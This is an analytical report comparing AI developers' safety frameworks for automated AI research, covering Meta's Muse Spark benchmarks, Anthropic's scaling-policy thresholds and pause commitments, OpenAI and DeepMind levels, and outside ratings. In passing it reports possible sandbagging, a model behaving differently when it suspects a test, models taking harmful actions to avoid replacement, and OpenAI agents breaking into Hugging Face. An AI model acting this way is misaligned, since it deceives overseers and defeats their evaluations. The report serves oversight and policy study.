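| Test | Muse Spark | Meta's cut-off | GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified, hard | 42.9% | About 50% | Not given | Not given | Not given |
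| MLE-Bench | 15.8% | 60% | 18.6% | 52.0% | 40.7% |
| AIRS-Bench | 0.65 | None given | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

Muse Spark beat the best human result on five of the 20 AIRS-Bench tasks, but on two of them it did so in fewer than half of its ten attempts. Meta concluded that the model's abilities were too limited to speed up AI development beyond the company's capacity to evaluate it, and rated the model's loss-of-control risk "moderate or lower".

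The software result is about seven points below the cut-off, closer than that conclusion suggests. But the cut-off is cautious, because the framework's two-hour checkpoint requires consistent success, while Meta would have taken notice of a model that solved half of a set of somewhat easier tasks.

On MLE-Bench, Muse Spark scored far below the cut-off, but the score may understate its ability. It was allowed up to 24 hours on each competition but stopped after about four on average. Meta takes this as a sign that the model can't manage long, open-ended projects, but better instructions or software might have kept it working. OpenAI reported 23.3% for GPT-5.4 on the same test, while Meta measured 18.6% for it, a gap Meta attributes to differences in the software around the model. The high scores for Claude and Gemini may overstate their ability, because both seemed to have memorized winning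 solutions to some competitions.

Meta acknowledges that the coding and competition tests use isolated tasks with clear success criteria, and that real research also needs collaboration and project management. A more basic problem is that Meta's threshold depends on whether AI development outpaces the company's evaluators, while the three benchmarks measure only the model's abilities. They don't show how much faster Meta's researchers work with Muse Spark, or how long the company's evaluators need to test a new model. Meta writes in its framework that it still has to establish a way to track how automated research affects the pace of progress.

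Muse Spark's scores could also understate its abilities if it deliberately underperformed, which is known as sandbagging. Apollo Research, an outside group that tested the model, found that it often recognised it was being tested, at the highest rate Apollo had seen. Meta looked for sandbagging and found little evidence of it, but concentrated on chemical and biological tasks, so the finding is more reassuring about weapons than about the AI research scores.

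Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) covers the successor that Meta released in July. It again rates loss of control "moderate or lower", although the model's AIRS-Bench score rose to 0.77. Some of that rise may come from changes in the test, since Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same model in both reports, went from 0.78 to 0.83. Muse Spark 1.1 still scored below its main competitors, including GPT-5.5 (0.86) and Claude Opus 4.8 (0.84).

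### Meta's pass marks for honesty and misalignment

A model that does AI research is more dangerous if it deceives the people supervising it. Meta therefore gives two example pass marks for models that reach a checkpoint such as the two-hour coding standard. The model must score at least 40% on MASK, which tests whether it stays honest when pressured to contradict what it believes. It must also take harmful actions in at most 50% of cases on Agentic Misalignment, which tests whether it will do harm to achieve its goal or avoid being replaced.

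These pass marks are lenient. Muse Spark passed MASK comfortably with 89.1%, and it passed the Agentic Misalignment test despite taking harmful actions in 47.7% of cases. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 took no harmful actions on that test, so a much stricter limit was achievable. Gemini 3.1 Pro would have failed narrowly, at 51.4%. Meta describes the pass marks as illustrative and open to revision.

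Meta reports a large improvement in Muse Spark 1.1, to 95.7% on MASK and 1.1% on Agentic Misalignment. However, the model's output expressed suspicion of a test in about 79% of the Agentic Misalignment runs, and its behaviour differed significantly between those runs and the rest. The 1.1% is therefore an uncertain guide to how the model would behave as a research assistant inside Meta, where there would be fewer signs of a test.

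## How do the four compare with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and what do critics say?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have thresholds for automated AI research, and in November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met its own. Their lead over Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and xAI is larger in testing and disclosure than in commitments. Anthropic now commits to delaying a dangerous model only in certain situations that depend on its competitors, so Microsoft's promise to pause is firmer as written.

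### Anthropic's two routes to the threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, gives two ways of meeting the threshold. One is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers for no more than five times what the staff cost. This resembles Amazon's threshold of full replacement. It is easier to meet than Microsoft's Critical level, which requires the automation to be cheap. A system that did all the research at three times the cost of the human researchers would meet Anthropic's threshold but not Microsoft's.

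The other route is a doubling of the pace of AI progress, which Anthropic defines as two years' normal progress in one year. In its example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, a ninefold gain overall. Two such years in one would bring a gain of 9 × 9, or 81 times. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than hiring or extra chips, caused much of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to accelerate further.

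Anthropic narrowed this route in July. Suppose a chip shortage would have halved the pace of progress, but AI systems doing research made up the loss. Progress would be twice as fast as without them, but no faster than before the shortage. Anthropic would not count this toward the threshold, because it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. Excluding this case makes sense if the worry is that testing will fall behind, since testers would face the same pace as before. But the company could come to depend on AI for half its progress without meeting the threshold.

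Once Anthropic meets the threshold, it plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' alignment, and published risk reports reviewed by at least one outside expert. Amazon, by contrast, plans mainly to stop its customers from using the capability.

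### What Anthropic gave up in version 3

Anthropic used to make a stronger promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The research organisation GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that, under that policy, the company would pause if it couldn't put those safeguards in place in time.

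Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety framework, dated 24 February 2026, separated what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic won't commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. It argues that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research.

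Anthropic now promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the threshold, and Anthropic also has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. The second is when every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk, and Anthropic can't yet do the same. In the most likely situation, a close race against at least one careless rival, Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" pausing. If it goes ahead partly because others are creating the same risk, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, must approve the risk report.

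The argument about competition has some force, but any company near the front can use it, and if they all do, nobody stops.

The rewrite also removed a lower threshold, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic (2026) had written on its policy page that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross that threshold, but that ruling it out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgment than the company would like. So Anthropic dropped the threshold just as its models were approaching it. However, it added another threshold for AI systems that a company relies on heavily and that could sabotage its work, which covers some of the same danger.

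### Anthropic meets its threshold

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold for automated AI research. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) compared successive versions of the filing and found that Anthropic based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The day before, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The two statements are consistent because the policy counts a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one that it has observed.

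The decision had been close for months. In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR had seen the unredacted report and, according to Zinner, calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

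Such estimates are far too uncertain for a gap of 0.03 to settle the matter. Outsiders also can't check the November decision, because Anthropic hasn't disclosed which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them, and its redactions hide most of METR's key evidence.

Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop. The first of its two promises to delay applies only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. Such evidence is unlikely, since *Building standards for the next phase of AI* lists OpenAI's planned automated AI researcher among the company's main goals.

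Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company would voluntarily wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic would also delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. The 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. Researchers can presumably keep using the previous model in the meantime, so the wait may not slow Anthropic much. But none of the four frameworks includes a similar waiting period.

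Anthropic may also revise its policy again. In a 2 November filing, it said it did not intend to let Claude design frontier models entirely by itself without effective human oversight, and was considering an amendment to keep people in charge, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026).

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, tracks "AI self-improvement" at two levels. A model is High if, compared with how OpenAI's researchers worked in 2024, its effect is like giving each of them a capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It is Critical if it can fully automate AI research. One sign would be a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

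When a model reaches OpenAI's High capability threshold, the company must have security controls during development and adequate safeguards before deployment. At the Critical threshold, it also needs safeguards during development, "irrespective of deployment plans", as quoted by METR. This covers models used only inside the company, while Amazon and Microsoft leave unclear whether their requirements apply to such use. But OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

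OpenAI has already had to apply the Critical level, though for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, of 1 September 2026, announced that Astra was the first model to reach it in any category. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, had already reported in August that the company was revising the framework and adding new monitoring that raises computing costs by about 20%. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the same day as Constantin's article, said the company was strengthening its safeguards because of early evidence about Astra and a security incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

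In November OpenAI published separate safeguards for research, internal use and release. It now trains frontier models without an internet connection and can stop a model's output in a research job within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). These measures limit what a model can do while it works on its successor, but not how fast the work goes.

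Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) also has two levels for automated AI research. A model reaches the first if its use has substantially accelerated AI progress from historical rates, wording that Meta's 2026 framework closely follows. It reaches the second if it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly comparable cost. DeepMind requires a safety case before it releases such a model, and has extended that requirement to large-scale internal use.

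The hypothetical model described earlier, which does about four-fifths of a research engineer's tasks, would probably be rated High at OpenAI, as it would be at Microsoft. It would not meet the full-replacement tests at Anthropic, DeepMind or Amazon. But the Anthropic and DeepMind frameworks, unlike Amazon's, could still cover it if progress sped up enough.

### What METR found in the texts

In December 2025, METR compared twelve frameworks without grading them, recording which elements each contained, with quotations. Six covered automated AI research: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Amazon, Microsoft and the coding company Magic. The table gives METR's findings for the seven companies compared here, and what has happened since.

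| Company | Automated AI research | Conditions for halting deployment | Conditions for halting development | Since December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | No revision found |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | Revised, with the same autonomy levels |
| Meta | No | Yes | Yes | Added automated AI research; replaced "Stop" with "Develop with Mitigations" |
| xAI | No | Yes | No | Added a condition on development, but no threshold for AI research |
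| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Made its promises to delay depend on competitors |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Began a rewrite in August 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | Weakened its pledge to pause, according to the Future of Life Institute |

Several of these entries no longer fully reflect the frameworks after the 2026 revisions. Meta's "No" on automated AI research is out of date. Anthropic's "Yes" on halting development is still technically right, but the commitment is now much narrower. A yes-or-no table can't show that kind of change, and it gives Amazon's single distant threshold the same "Yes" as OpenAI's two levels.

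### Scores against aviation and nuclear power

SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, took a stricter approach in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). It scored the same twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

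Even the leader therefore fell well short of what other AI companies had shown to be possible. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Stelling and colleagues also found measures against loss of control "vastly underdeveloped", with companies describing research directions instead of safeguards. This finding is directly relevant to Meta, which covers automated AI research under loss of control.

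One criterion was whether a company has a senior executive responsible for risk. Anthropic scored 75%. Microsoft scored 25% because it mentioned a related role without much detail. That put it ahead of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which scored zero, as did Amazon, Meta and xAI.

The study's main criticism is that the frameworks leave companies too much discretion. Most use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions like pausing development, and it is often unclear who makes the final decision. Some companies also measure their risk against that of competitors, which could lower standards across the industry.

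Microsoft responds that qualitative thresholds allow flexibility while evaluation methods are immature. Anthropic likewise argues that it can't yet specify which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and that a fixed list of safeguards is too rigid. Anthropic has had to rewrite its threshold for automated AI research repeatedly, which partly supports these arguments. But a company can stay flexible about tests and still specify who decides and whether it will pause. Microsoft, for example, could keep its qualitative levels and define whether "deployment" includes use by its own engineers.

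In their scoring, Stelling and colleagues checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was or whether the company kept it. The scoring involved judgment, and it was done before Meta, Microsoft, xAI and Anthropic revised their frameworks in 2026.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses companies' conduct as well as their documents. For the July edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence collected up to 3 June. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The institute did not grade Amazon or Microsoft.

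| Company | Overall | Score (maximum 4.3) | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | C- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | D | F |

The reviewers found "gaping holes" in xAI's evaluations, including a lack of any data on automated AI research, and no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a decision about deployment. xAI's argument that loss-of-control scenarios are too speculative to specify doesn't explain the missing data, because the company could test Grok's research engineering without specifying such a scenario. xAI's June framework, which came after the institute had stopped collecting evidence, partly addresses the lack of a deployment procedure by making deployment depend on acceptable risk, but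 it doesn't address the gaps in the evaluations.

The reviewers wanted measurable thresholds from Meta, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as well. Meta's cut-offs for its AI research tests only partly meet that demand because they measure only ability. The reviewers also urged OpenAI to assess the risks of using a model internally before its staff use it widely.

The Future of Life Institute campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, so it is not neutral. Two of its indicators are whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. xAI did not answer the survey, which may have lowered its grades, but that can't explain why they were failing or near-failing in every area.

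### Individual critics

Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracked AI companies' safety practices on the website AI Lab Watch, criticized xAI's August 2025 framework soon after it appeared for using MASK, the test of honesty under pressure, as its criterion for loss of control. He argued that the test reveals almost nothing about catastrophic misalignment. xAI dropped the criterion in 2026 without publishing a replacement.

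Other critics think the leading companies' frameworks are inadequate too. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an international halt to the development of superintelligence, objects that they rest on the assumption that a company can recognise danger in time and control it. As Zinner found, Anthropic admitted in its November filings that in the past it had failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, which gives this objection some support.

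The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) makes a similar objection to Anthropic's 14-day wait in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He argues that a company that can't see where the danger begins should stop, and that waiting two weeks per model barely slows it down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) considers a halt neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He proposes legal speed limits on self-improvement instead. The two disagree mainly about whether a slower race would leave enough time to make the systems safe, which a safety framework can't settle.

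Critics pay less attention to Amazon and Microsoft and mostly discuss them in surveys of the whole industry, perhaps because the companies' own models are less prominent. As a result, few critics have publicly challenged Amazon's very high threshold or Microsoft's ambiguity about internal use.

### Whether the gap is narrowing

On paper, the four companies are now closer to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, partly because those three promise less than they did. According to the Future of Life Institute, all three, along with Meta, have weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. Meta's framework now earns a grade only one step below DeepMind's. Anthropic has added a condition about competitors to its promise to pause, which Microsoft's promise doesn't have.

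Such promises are easier to keep when a company's models are far from the threshold. Amazon's models have failed well-defined engineering tasks, so its promise not to deploy a fully automated researcher has not yet constrained it. Anthropic weakened its pledge when its models were getting close. Microsoft and Amazon might do the same in that position.

The gap remains wide in testing and disclosure. Anthropic gave METR access to confidential data on how fast Anthropic's research is accelerating, and Amodei says the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI publishes its agents' success rates on real research tasks. Meta and Amazon publish tests of individual models, but Microsoft and xAI have published nothing comparable. If AI began to speed up research sharply at either company, outsiders could hardly tell from its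 public reports.
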